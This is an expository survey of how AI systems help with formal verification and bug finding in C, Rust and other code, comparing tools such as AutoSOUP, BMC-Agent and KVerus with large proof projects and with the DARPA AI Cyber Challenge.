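An earlier system, described by Tihanyi, Charalambous and colleagues in *A New Era in Software Security*, treats every failure as a bug. It passes each counterexample from a model checker to a language model, which rewrites the code until the checker accepts it. In a program that squares 456,533, the model switched to a larger variable type so that the result would fit. Treating every failure as a bug is reasonable when the checker has followed a small program from its first line, since the counterexample is then a complete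 run. But the same policy would rewrite our correct loop because of a counterexample that can't occur.

The opposite mistake, assuming away a real bug, is more dangerous. Adding an assumption can complete almost any proof, even one about vulnerable code. For the loop in which n can be negative, the precondition n ≥ 0 is enough. This precondition is a repair if every caller guarantees it, but it hides a vulnerability if some caller passes on an unchecked number from the network.

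Li and Zhou's team found this mistake in the handling of a real Android bug, where a language model and human reviewers had both dismissed the warning. An audio driver checks that a number is at most 16, then uses it as the limit of a loop that fills a 16-item array. The check is insufficient because the number has 64 bits and the driver copies it into a 32-bit variable, which turns −(2^32 − 17) into 17. That negative number passes the check, but the loop's limit becomes 17 and the loop writes past the end of the array.

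A model could make the same mistake when preparing code for an analyzer by restricting the input to the plausible range of 0 to 16. The analyzer would then correctly find no error in the restricted version. The team's system, EVIDENT, therefore makes the model leave such inputs unrestricted and lets the analyzer decide. On 200 warnings, 40 of them real bugs, EVIDENT dismissed 102 of the 160 false alarms and none of the bugs. When the same language model made the final decision itself, it was slightly more accurate overall but dismissed 11 to 18 real bugs.

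### AutoSOUP

*AutoSOUP* (Amusuo, Le Lievre and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name that automates most of this sorting for memory safety in C. The system uses CBMC, so its proofs have the same limit on loop passes. Language models propose parts of the proof, and ordinary software controls the order of the work and tests each proposal.

AutoSOUP starts from one function and the file that contains it. It lets code outside that file return any value, then raises the number of loop passes wherever more passes could expose an error. This produces many counterexamples that the full program would never allow. For each one, a model proposes a precondition that excludes it, and AutoSOUP compares the precondition with the places that call the function:

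- If every caller meets the precondition, it becomes a stated assumption of the proof.
- If a caller breaks it without causing an error, the model loosens it and checks again.
- If a caller breaks it and causes an error, AutoSOUP reports a bug.

CBMC could verify an average of 413 out of 580 memory-safety properties per function before this stage and 532 out of 539 after it. (The paper reports that 71% of properties failed beforehand, but according to its own counts, 71% passed.) Most of the failures therefore disappeared once the proof included assumptions about the surrounding code.

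One failure that did not disappear was in RIOT, an operating system for small devices. A function copies part of a web-style address into a fixed-size buffer. CBMC reported a write past the end, and the model proposed a limit on the text's length as a precondition. AutoSOUP then traced the text back to a public function that accepts it from the user, and found no length check along the way. The precondition would have completed the proof, but it also describes the vulnerability, because a user who supplies text over the limit can overflow the buffer.

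The researchers tested AutoSOUP on 177 functions from four embedded operating systems. In 57 of them, they had restored 60 known vulnerabilities by undoing the fixes. AutoSOUP produced valid proof set-ups for 93% of the 57 functions and exposed 40 of the vulnerabilities. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which had the same goal but no prescribed method, produced valid set-ups for 32% and exposed 17 vulnerabilities. In 14 of the cases Codex missed, its model of the surrounding code was inaccurate, and its proofs often contained assumptions that excluded the vulnerable states. In six of its 20 misses, AutoSOUP found the relevant precondition, but the surrounding code or the default settings already guaranteed it.

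AutoSOUP also reported 63 new potential violations when it analyzed one file at a time and 99 when it included neighbouring files. Amusuo and colleagues confirmed 20 new vulnerabilities but reviewed only some of the reports, so the share of false alarms is unknown. Maintainers have fixed five of the 20, but thought an attacker could reach four of those five only after compromising the application. Amusuo and colleagues acknowledge in the paper's ethics appendix that attackers could use the system to find vulnerabilities before patches exist.

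### Agentic model checking

AutoSOUP checks one chosen function at a time. BMC-Agent, which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) present in *Agentic Model Checking*, works through a whole codebase and writes a contract for every function. The models draft each contract from the function's code and the way other functions call it.

The paper's example is a function called read_u32, which reads four bytes from a given address without checking that four bytes are there. A model first proposes the precondition that the address is not null. CBMC returns a counterexample in which the address is valid but fewer than four bytes follow it. The program's callers all check the length first, so the model strengthens the precondition to require four readable bytes, and CBMC proves the function safe. But the function is public, so a different program could call it with too little data. Whether that would be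 a security bug depends on which inputs the function is meant to handle from outside callers.

BMC-Agent puts each counterexample through up to four tests:

1. It replaces the stand-ins for called functions with their real code, and checks whether the failure remains.
2. It moves up through the callers, using the solver to ask whether each one could supply the bad values.
3. A model writes a program that starts at the top of this chain of calls, and BMC-Agent runs it and watches for a crash.
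4. A model judges whether the state could occur in the deployed system, since a test program can set up hardware states that are impossible in reality.

When a counterexample fails one of these tests, a model proposes a tighter contract to exclude it. CBMC checks the function without its callers, so it can't establish whether they already satisfy the new clause or whether the clause hides a real failure. BMC-Agent therefore uses a separate solver query to check the clause at the known calls.

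The researchers ran BMC-Agent on 600 functions of VibeOS, an operating system written largely by AI. CBMC produced 3,670 counterexamples, which BMC-Agent merged into 785 groups. Of these, 161 reached the final judgement and 43 became bug reports. Manual review confirmed 21 of the reports. Even after all four tests, the other 22 depended on further assumptions or did not show a reachable bug. FM-Agent, which uses a language model to judge code without a solver, made 120 reports on the same code, and reviewers confirmed 20.

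BMC-Agent added nothing on small programs that CBMC could already handle. On 27 tasks from an Amazon code library, it proved 18 of 20 safe programs and found all seven bugs without a false alarm, the same result as CBMC alone. With a different model checker, ESBMC, it raised two false alarms on the same tasks. It helped with larger code, finding the error in 18 of 29 tasks based on Linux drivers, all with a reachable error, while CBMC alone found 10. Linux has since accepted 14 fixes based on its reports, and the researchers confirmed 68 defects in eleven other projects.

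Another experiment tested BMC-Agent with parts removed. On 47 functions, the complete system found 11 confirmed bugs, but only one without the final judgement about whether a state is realistic. The system uses that judgement to decide which contracts to repair as well as to filter bug reports, which may explain the size of the drop. In this system, the same judgement supports both the proofs and the bug reports, although the experiment did not measure its effect on the proofs.

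### Repairing proofs in Rust

KVerus (Liu, Wang and colleagues, *KVERUS*, 2026) deals with a different situation, in which people have already written the specification and only the proof is missing. It is built for Verus, the Rust verifier whose long solver proofs were mentioned earlier.

One of its repairs closely resembles our loop. A function checks whether one list occurs inside another, and its precondition requires the first list to be no longer than the second. The loop's test subtracts the first list's length from the second's. Verus reported that the result might be negative, because it checks loops separately from the surrounding function and does not carry over the function's preconditions. KVerus classified the error as a loop invariant problem, looked up the relevant Verus documentation, and prompted a language model to make a minimal change without adding assumptions or changing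 the specification. The model copied the precondition into the invariant, and the proof succeeded. This repair required knowledge of Verus more than insight into how the program could fail.

KVerus proved 251 of 313 single-file tasks and 183 of 359 tasks that depended on other files. The same language model, prompted repeatedly with Verus's error messages but without KVerus's other information, proved 139 of the single-file tasks and 16 of the others.

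The gap on the larger tasks comes mostly from the difficulty of finding the right definitions and lemmas. A typical task from CortenMM, the memory-management part of a Rust operating system, used about 14 lemmas. KVerus proved 52 of the 166 CortenMM tasks, but only seven when the researchers removed its lemma search. In practical use on CortenMM, KVerus verified 23 previously unverified functions and introduced six new lemmas.

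Updates to Verus cause failures too. AutoVerus, an older proof-writing tool, fell from 234 successes to 178 on the same three benchmarks between two Verus versions released less than five months apart. The drop came after Verus began to require explicit arguments that certain code terminates. KVerus, which looks up current documentation, fell only from 254 to 251.

In another case, KVerus's repeated failures pointed to an error in the specification, which described how a processor may skip part of a memory table while locking a region of it. KVerus could not prove that this step preserved the system's invariants. A human expert found that the specification lacked two conditions, one that keeps the processor's position inside the region and one that prevents it from skipping the region's starting node. KVerus proved 10 of the 15 steps in this group of specifications, and manual inspection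 traced the remaining failures to the specifications themselves. People had to diagnose these failures because KVerus had no procedure for doing so.

### What a bug hunter would also need

Verification and bug finding overlap most clearly in determining whether the program can reach a bad state. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes an AI system for finding vulnerabilities in which one agent filters out implausible suspicions by checking whether anything calls the suspicious code and whether an existing safeguard already protects it. This is much like AutoSOUP's examination of callers. However, the bug finder passes uncertain cases on for testing, because a failed test uses few resources, while a verifier like AutoSOUP has to leave an uncertain property unproved.

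Suspecting a bad state is easier than showing that it can't occur. In tests by Li and Song, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged, without a solver, whether programs were memory-safe. It missed only 4 of 1,266 violations but raised 354 false alarms. The verifier CPAchecker made no errors but left 247 cases undecided. The model's low number of misses is less impressive than it looks, because a model can miss few violations by flagging many programs, and an "unsafe" verdict doesn't include an input that causes the failure.

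Inventing invariants is a further skill, and a bug hunter can manage without it because finding a bug takes only one failing run. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-4.1 proposed an invariant that a pass of the loop did not preserve. The model then weakened the invariant to a statement about remainders after division by 4, or deleted it, when it should have made the invariant depend on a variable called `flag`. The weaker statement was true on every pass but was not strong enough to prove the final property.

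This separates the two skills only partly. To find the invariant i ≤ n for our loop, one has to notice that i starts no higher than n, rises by one each time and stops when the two are equal. A bug hunter who notices the same thing knows not to bother with i = 70, and can find n = −1 by checking where the observation could fail.

Organizing lemmas and satisfying the checker have less to do with finding bugs, since a bug hunter can crash a program without naming a lemma. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) examines proofs for another verifier. About 20% of the errors involved lemmas, and most of those came from a missing instruction to apply one.

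How much the skills overlap therefore depends on the verification job. AutoSOUP and BMC-Agent start with C code that has no written contracts, and much of their work is finding out which bad states the program can reach. The stage that does this is the most expensive of AutoSOUP's three. KVerus starts with a specification and a library of lemmas, so it can complete many proofs without looking for a failing input. An AI that is good at proofs but poor at finding bugs would be most useful on projects like CortenMM, where people have already written the specifications that most existing C code lacks.

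## What bugs have AI verification projects found?

Verification projects found bugs long before AI could write proofs. Before researchers proved the seL4 microkernel correct in 2009, testing and early use had found 16 defects in its C code. The proof exposed another 144. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the proof's length as 200,000 lines, for 8,700 lines of C.

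AI makes it much easier to attempt proofs that code meets its specification. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing these proofs suits language models well, because the proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model can try again. But if the code violates its specification, every attempt will fail, and eventually the model or a person has to check whether the code is at fault.

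Verification projects find some bugs when a proof fails, and others while writing down what the code should do, testing it, or just reading it. A bug that Claude notices while reading a file is weak evidence about how well proving finds bugs, even if Claude was reading the file to verify it.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest of the AI projects, which started from fuzzing. The company's Frontier Red Team worked with Theorem, a formal methods company, and used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had harnesses because they all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software.

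A fuzzing harness contains most of a specification. It passes a string of bytes to a library, and the test fails if the program crashes. A fuzzer checks this only for the strings it tries. The matching theorem is that no string causes a crash, so it also covers rare cases like the eight lengths that the faulty length check handles incorrectly.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that, for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their code). The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them.

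Using the harnesses meant nobody had to write down what each of the 123 libraries is for, but the resulting property is fairly weak. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it. The theorem also covers only code that the harness can reach, and a library may have many functions that no harness calls.

The proofs concern machine code for RISC-V processors, running in a model of the Linux operating system. Claude proved the property of the machine code that the compiler produced from C, so the result does not depend on the compiler being correct. However, most servers use other processors. Compiling the same C code for one of those produces different machine code, and the theorem does not directly apply to it.

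Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports 180 million lines of proof. That is about 750,000 lines for each entry point and 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, says Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq for the same project. The two figures may count different files, since tools generate much of the text in large proofs, and neither is a good measure of difficulty.

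Anthropic reports that Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to press accounts, the proof attempts exposed hundreds of bugs. OSS-Fuzz had already been testing these libraries, so many of the easily found crashes had presumably been fixed before Claude started. Claude was trying to prove that the libraries could not crash, but it found many new crashes in the process, and inputs that make a library misuse memory are what vulnerability hunters look for.

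This is the best evidence so far that a model that can prove software correct can also find bugs, but the total doesn't show how many of the discoveries depended on proof. Claude had to study each library before it could prove anything about it, and a model that reads that much code will notice some mistakes without attempting a proof.

In a separate test with seven planted bugs, random testing missed five and the proof missed none, according to press accounts. A false theorem has no valid proof, so the proof can miss a bug only if the theorem doesn't cover it, for example because the harness never calls the faulty function. The result is therefore good evidence that the theorems covered the places where the researchers put the bugs. It is weaker evidence that Claude can tell whether a proof failed because of a bug or because it needs more work, which is the difficult part of sorting failed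 proofs.

### Proofs about Signal

Avoiding crashes is only a small part of what a messaging app has to do. An app that didn't check who sent a message would accept forgeries, but could still be proven never to crash. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind project to prove security properties, which are harder to prove than the absence of crashes. The project used AlphaProof Code, a system whose agents write proofs in Lean, to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to individual machine instructions.

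Lowe's analysis of the Needham-Schroeder protocol covered only its design. A programmer can still make mistakes when implementing a sound design, and the Signal proof is meant to rule out such mistakes.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the proof covers only a compiled harness for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of libsignal, Signal's code library. Ganglani (2026), in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code*, warns against reading the result as a claim that Signal has no bugs. The reported length ranges from over three million lines in Kohli and Chaudhuri's summary to about 6.5 million in EconoTimes. Agents based on Google's Gemini models wrote the proofs, and Ferreira (2026), in *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, attributes the speed to cooperation between the agents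 and people.

The main result of AlphaProof Code is a successful proof, which is strong evidence that AI can prove demanding security properties of real programs. That success alone is not evidence that the same system can find violations, because a prover working on correct code can finish without ever finding a bug.

DeepMind also put historical bugs back into the code to see how the system would respond. The kind of response determines what such a test shows. For example, if a restored bug made the receiving phone skip its check on the sender, the proof would get stuck at the step that relies on the check, and an agent could simply report this. That report alone would show that the specification rules out the bug.

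An agent could also prove that the altered program is insecure by showing that some sequence of messages makes the phone accept a forgery. This would be much better evidence of offensive skill, because the sequence is the plan for an attack. To carry it out, an attacker would still have to get a real phone to accept those messages.

The system's response to restored bugs is poor evidence of its ability to find new ones, because the researchers already know that each bug is there and that the specification should exclude it. Gemini's training data may also have included descriptions of the bug or the code that fixed it.

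### The liblzma decoder

*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller project that shows the work behind a proof in much more detail. The project used AI agents to verify the memory safety of part of liblzma, the compression library behind the widely used xz tools. An attacker hid a backdoor in xz in 2024, but a proof of memory safety would not have stopped that attack because it used the release process, not a memory bug.

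The agents ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. They proved that 22 decoder functions and five supporting functions are memory-safe when callers meet the functions' preconditions, and that any result a function returns matches a mathematical model of what it should compute. People wrote and reviewed the models and specifications. The agents wrote the proofs and could suggest changes to a specification, but a person had to approve each change. Rocq checked the finished proofs.

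One function, lzma_decode, took up most of the effort. It has 338 lines of C, and its proof has 183,268 lines. The agents needed 1,595 sessions over 70 days. Tools generated another 775,768 lines that only state intermediate goals, so the development has under 200,000 lines or about a million, depending on whether those are counted.

The work exposed one defect in the library. A program with no input to decode may pass the raw decoder a null pointer, which is an address that points to nothing. The decoder then adds zero to the null pointer and later subtracts one null pointer from another. The C standard that the team used defines neither operation, so a compiler may assume that they never happen. On most machines both operations harmlessly give zero, and it is hard to see how an attacker could exploit them.

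The precondition for lzma_decode excludes this call, so the finished theorem doesn't cover the one case in which the project found a defect. The exclusion is reasonable as long as it is public, as it is here, but a user who saw only that the decoder was "verified" would not know about it.

The team also found a violation that liblzma's developers already knew about and had noted in a source comment. One calculation forms an address just before the start of an array, which the C standard forbids. The proof uses a definition of C that allows this as long as the program never uses the address to read or write, so the team left the code alone and completed the proof. Whether verification counts something as a bug can depend on which definition of the language the proof uses.

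Testing found more mistakes than proving did, but they were in the team's own model, not in liblzma. Before starting the proofs, the researchers ran the model and the real decoder on the same sample inputs and compared the results. The differences led to six corrections to the model.

In one episode, an agent reasoned as a bug hunter would and concluded there was no bug. The decoder processes data in chunks, some of which are compressed and others it only has to copy. The agent needed to show that the outer decoder never gets ready to copy a chunk while the inner decoder has received a size but has not yet been reset. The invariant did not exclude this state, so the goal was unprovable.

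The agent stopped and traced how the code could reach the bad state. It found that the code sets the size only while handling a compressed chunk, and that this path never leads to copying. It reported this argument and proposed a stronger invariant. The owner of the specification checked the reasoning and approved the change, and agents then proved the new condition at nine places in the code. If the agent had found a path to the bad state, the same investigation would have ended in a bug report.

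Most of the text in the proof has little to do with such reasoning. In the 28 files that contain the separated parts of the lzma_decode proof, only about 2% of the lines step through the program. About 42% belong to blocks that appear word for word in several proofs, and one argument with 18 parts appears 63 times. After finishing the proofs, agents also made them faster to check, repeatedly cutting single steps from 40 seconds or more to less than one second. An AI could be excellent at this kind of work without being any better at finding bugs.

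The proof system could not handle some of the library's original control flow, so the team rewrote it, and the theorem applies to the published library only if the two versions behave the same. The proof assumes that the functions for allocating and freeing memory work correctly. It does not show that the decoder always finishes or cover the code that reads the .xz file format. The team had no human-only project for comparison, so the number of sessions does not show how much labour the agents saved.

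### Bugs in Apple's cryptography

*A blueprint for formal verification of Apple corecrypto*, from May 2026, is a useful comparison because it mentions no AI prover. Corecrypto, the cryptographic library in Apple's operating systems, runs on more than 2.5 billion devices. Apple's engineers wanted to prove that their code for two new algorithms, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, computes what the official standards require. Both algorithms should resist attacks by future quantum computers.

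The engineers translated the C code by hand into Cryptol, a language for describing cryptographic algorithms, and used a tool to check that the translation matched the code. Another tool converted the Cryptol version into Isabelle, a proof system comparable to Rocq. The engineers also translated the standards into Isabelle by hand and proved that the two Isabelle versions agree, which took more than 50,000 proof steps. Apple had written some routines directly in processor instructions for speed, and the engineers proved each of these equivalent to the C routine it replaces.

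The work exposed a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA. Without it, numbers could in rare cases leave the range the code expected, and the output would be wrong. Apple writes that the existing tests would not have detected the bug.

Tests can easily miss this kind of bug. Suppose a routine adds two numbers and stores the result in a 16-bit variable, which can hold at most 32,767. The addition is safe if neither number exceeds 16,383. The routine before it should reduce large values but lacks that step, and once in a billion runs it passes on two values of 20,000. Their sum of 40,000 wraps round to −25,536. Tests of the second routine within its proper range all pass, and tests of both routines together almost never produce the bad pair. An attempt to prove the whole sequence correct fails immediately, because the proof must show that the second routine can safely handle everything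 the first can output.

Apple's engineers also found a mathematical error, rather than a software bug, in a proof by someone outside the company. They fixed the proof for the specific values their code uses.

The missing step was a correctness bug, and Apple does not describe it as exploitable. The proofs assume that the compiler works properly, and they do not cover every message length for ML-DSA. They also do not cover whether the code leaks secrets, which Apple checked with other methods.

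It is hard to attribute the bugs that AI verification projects have found simply to the broad abilities of language models, because engineers at Apple and on the seL4 project also found bugs when they set out to prove code correct. The reason was much the same, since a proof has to deal with rare cases that testers do not reach and readers tend to skip.

### Bugs found while writing the model

Verification projects find some bugs before the proof is finished, or even before the program is written. Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, began formal verification when it had only a design document for a rule about account balances. According to its *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, researchers modelled the design in Rocq and tried to prove fee solvency, roughly that accounts can pay the fees they owe. Within a few weeks they found a flaw in a balance check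 that looked only at the sender. They did this first proof by hand. Fuzzing could not have found the flaw at that stage because there was no code to run.

In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) applied Claude Opus 5.5 to CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. For each function, an agent writes a line-by-line copy in Lean, and the system compares the copy with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. An agent tries to prove things about the copy only after this comparison. A second agent, which did not write the copy, has to accept the work.

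One example calculates how many numbers are in a Python range. Counting from 0 up to but not including 10 in steps of 3 gives 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the formula gives 1 + (10 − 1 − 0)/3 = 4. The Lean copy reproduces the way C's arithmetic wraps around when numbers become too large. If the original gives a wrong answer for huge numbers, the copy gives the same wrong answer, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the bug. The bug appears only when the agent tries to state and prove what the function should return.

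Agents had completed 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, with 613,318 lines of Lean. The work led to 418 bug reports, roughly one for every ten functions. Most were minor, but about 55 described ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. Andrews and Zhang explain that bugs occur in odd situations, such as when an object changes a dictionary while Python is looking up that object in it. But Python has no precise written definition, so its developers may not agree that every report describes a bug.

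In a much more casual attempt, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Opus 5.5 to formalize the company's toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 code changes that fixed bugs, including race conditions, which are errors that depend on the timing of different parts of a program. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that the bugs were real but point out that a run like this can find bugs very effectively without showing that the remaining code is correct, because a checked proof covers only the model and specification the AI chose to write.

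The security company Trail of Bits audited Miden, a zero-knowledge virtual machine that runs programs and produces cryptographic evidence that it ran them correctly. That evidence covers individual runs and does not verify Miden's own code. Before the code review began, Trail of Bits had AI agents build custom tools and formal models, and it reports that six months of this work helped it find real issues. It credits the tools and models together, so the audit is evidence that formal modelling can help reviewers, but it does not show that a failed proof exposed any particular bug.

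These cases suggest that a good part of the benefit comes from stating exactly what a program does. This takes less skill than completing a proof, and a bug hunter could stop there. Skill at finding bugs depends only weakly on skill at verification, since an AI could learn to write models that expose bugs without becoming good enough to finish difficult proofs about them.

### Does a prover have to be a bug finder?

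The AI systems in these projects are mostly general models. Claude wrote the proofs for the OSS-Fuzz libraries, liblzma and CPython, and Gemini powers AlphaProof Code. General models can also find bugs by reading code, so one would expect them to produce both proofs and bug reports even if the two skills were unrelated. The projects show that the skills occur together in these models, but not that a model needs one to have the other.

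A better test gives the same model the same code and changes only the task. In Category Labs' later work on real C++ code, frontier models often missed bugs in ordinary review but found them when asked for Rocq proofs, according to a passage quoted in Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026). This was an observation from practice, not a controlled experiment. The models may also have spent far more time on the proofs than on the reviews, in which case longer reviews might have found the same bugs.

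In *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), Anthropic's Frontier Red Team compared four ways of finding logic bugs with language models, and the simplest worked best. Logic bugs break the unwritten rules for how a program should behave and rarely cause a crash, so ordinary automated tools tend to miss them. According to *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026), the two leading methods were reading the source code for flaws and attempting an informal proof that the program is correct. An informal proof is an argument in ordinary language, written without a proof checker, and each place where the argument fails may reveal a bug.

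In one case, the team asked Claude to prove that safe Rust, the part of the language that should never touch invalid memory, is safe. Claude found dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program that reads memory it has already freed, because of a compiler bug more than seven years old. Asking for a proof was a productive way to search for bugs here, but Claude did not have to write one that a proof checker such as Rocq or Lean would accept. Reading the code was also among the best methods. So a model can find serious bugs by looking for reasons why code is correct, and it does not need to be able to write a formal proof to find them.

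Conversely, nothing in these projects rules out a model that can write formal proofs for correct code with a good specification but is poor at finding bugs. The liblzma proof needed a great deal of work that would not help someone find bugs, and over 70 days it exposed only one defect, which was probably harmless. That low count could be due to well-tested code as easily as to a model that is weak at finding bugs, and the high count for CPython is partly due to how many odd cases Python allows.

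Even a narrow prover would help a bug hunter search faulty code, because each obligation it proves is one less place to look. The prover might be unable to identify which of the remaining obligations is false, or what input would trigger the failure. The agent in the liblzma project could investigate the goal it was stuck on, but a person or another AI could have done that instead.

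## Can an AI find bugs without proving anything?

AI systems find many bugs in well-tested software without completing any formal proofs, so skill at finding bugs does not depend on skill at writing formal proofs. It may still depend on working out what a program should do, which verification also requires.

### The usual loop

Most AI bug finders follow roughly these steps:

1. Read the code and note which inputs an attacker controls.
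2. Guess an assumption that the code relies on and that such an input might break.
3. Build an input that should break it.
4. Run the program on that input under a memory-error detector.
5. Drop the suspicion if nothing goes wrong. Otherwise, report the bug together with the input.

The detector matters because a program that reads one byte past the end of a buffer often keeps running normally. AddressSanitizer, a widely used detector, stops the program at the bad read and reports its location. People can then accept that the bug is real without trusting the model that found it, much as a proof checker lets them accept a proof without trusting its source.

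Language models are useful for guessing where bugs might be. Anthropic describes how Claude Opus 4.6 found bugs without special tools or prompts. It used past fixes to find similar bugs that nobody had fixed, spotted patterns that often cause trouble, or worked out which input would break a piece of logic.

*Code-Augur* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in Little CMS, a library that converts colors between formats. A pixel format declares how many channels each pixel has, such as three for red, green and blue, and this number should match the one the color space implies. One function appears to check this, but it accepts any format with a certain wildcard label. A crafted color profile can therefore declare 13 channels for a color space that has one. The program only stores the two numbers at first, so nothing goes wrong until a loop tries to read 13 channels from a four-byte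 buffer.

A model that reads the check may well conclude that the numbers always agree. The usual loop never tests that conclusion, because it runs the program only on inputs the model already suspects. Luo and colleagues consider this a major weakness. When such a system reports no bugs, its users can't tell whether the code is sound or the model made a bad assumption.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

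The Little CMS bug comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. According to the review *SoK* (2026), teams had to build systems that find and patch vulnerabilities in real C and Java projects without human help. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 42 teams competed in the semifinals and seven reached the final in August 2025, where their systems searched 54 million lines of code. The organizers had planted 70 vulnerabilities in that code.

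Together, the systems found 54 of the 70 vulnerabilities (77%) and patched 43 (61%), according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. A patch took 45 minutes on average. DARPA's written announcement instead gives 86% and 68%, which match the same counts out of 63. In the semifinals a year earlier, 37% were found and 25% were patched.

The systems also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, counts 12 in Java code and six in C, including one that the project's maintainers found and patched at about the same time. These 18 are better evidence of practical skill than the planted bugs, which may have been easier to find.

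A team could score by submitting an input that triggered a vulnerability, without showing that any code was safe. The winning system, Atlantis, relied mainly on fuzzers and concolic executors. A concolic executor runs the program on a real input, records the condition at each branch, and uses a solver to find a new input that takes a different branch. According to Luo and colleagues, the language models in Atlantis supported this work by writing starting inputs in the right file format, choosing which code to target, and trying to complete an attack when the fuzzer reached a dangerous line but could not trigger an error there. Atlantis used solvers to reach one more path through the program, whereas verifiers use them to rule out failures on every path.

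The runner-up, Buttercup, made over 100,000 requests to language models and had an accuracy above 90%, according to its developer, Trail of Bits (2025). The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, $82,000 of it on language models and the rest on computing. Each successful task cost about $152.

Language models may depend less on fuzzers now than they did then. Luo and colleagues ran Atlantis and the coding tool Claude Code with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 39 vulnerabilities from the contest. Claude Code, which mostly reads the code and runs whatever tests it chooses, found 32, and Atlantis found 25. Both had four hours per challenge on 12 processor cores, which probably hurt Atlantis more because it is built around fuzzing.

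### Four ways to look for logic bugs

Logic bugs rarely cause a crash, so they are a harder test of whether a bug finder can work without a specification. If a compression library returns the wrong data, only someone who knows what the data should be can see the mistake.

The December 2026 Anthropic study that turned up the old Rust compiler bug also tested its four methods on 21 logic bugs that developers had since fixed. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, lists nine from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression libraries zstd and Brotli. The methods, all with the model Claude Mythos 5, were:

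- agentic code review, in which the model reads the source code, forms suspicions and tests them;
- informal correctness proofs, in which it argues in ordinary language that the code is right;
- fuzzing, with the model's help in recognizing wrong behavior;
- symbolic execution, in which an engine follows the code with symbols in place of particular values and uses a solver to look for values that break a rule.

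None of these methods requires a machine-checked proof, but fuzzing and symbolic execution need a rule precise enough for a computer to test, which amounts to a small formal specification. Code review and informal proofs can work from a rule in ordinary language.

The model received the faulty code but not the fix, and could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each of three runs per bug. A bug counted as found if an input made the faulty and fixed versions give different results. In the blind trials, the model had to work out for itself which rule the code broke. In the informed trials, the researchers told it. Pogorelec gives these scores out of 21:

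| Method | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

Even the 13 bugs counted under symbolic execution came from the model reading the source code, and the engine confirmed only two of them.

With so few bugs, the gap between code review and informal proofs could be chance, but the effect of the hint is much larger. Given the rule, Mythos 5 found nearly every violation by either method, so much of the difficulty in the blind trials must have come from working out what the code should do. However, the hint also identified which of a library's many rules was worth checking, which is help that someone verifying code against a full specification doesn't get.

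Newer models did better in blind code review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) points out that newer models have memorized some of the old bugs, which may explain some of the improvement. Memorization is less likely to explain the 316 other bugs that the models found in the old versions of these projects. Developers already knew about or had fixed 189 of those, and the researchers are reporting the remaining 127.

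The researchers also searched current software and found that any local macOS user could use a helper program to change the owner of system files and so take full control of the machine. Protections against memory errors do not prevent this, because the flaw is not a memory error.

Informal proofs were especially productive on the Linux eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before the kernel runs them. They exposed more than a hundred cases in which its analysis was unsound. One, from 2020, let a local user gain extra privileges. A certain 64-bit pointer is never null, so its bits are never all zero, but the verifier applied this fact to a comparison of only the lower 32 bits. Those can all be zero even when the full address isn't, so the comparison could succeed where the verifier assumed that it couldn't.

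The verifier has to follow an unusually clear rule, which is that any program it accepts must be safe to run. The search was therefore similar to the informed trials, in which the model found every bug using informal proofs. Informal proofs may work best when the purpose of the code is clear, while ordinary review may work best when the model has to guess the purpose.

### Writing the assumptions down

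In Luo and colleagues' system, Code-Augur, a model that judges a piece of code to be safe has to add the assumptions behind that judgment to the source code as an assertion. A fuzzer then tries to make the assertion fail.

In Little CMS, the assertion could be that the two channel counts are equal. The fuzzer can break it with just a profile that gives counts of 13 and 1, which is easier to find than an input that also gets through the later steps and causes the crash. When an assertion fails, the model decides whether the code has a real bug or the assertion was too strict. If it was too strict, the model revises it and the fuzzer tries again.

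This closely resembles repairing a failed proof, except when no counterexample turns up. Code-Augur then keeps the assertion and moves on, although the fuzzer has tried only some of the inputs. A verifier still has to prove the assertion.

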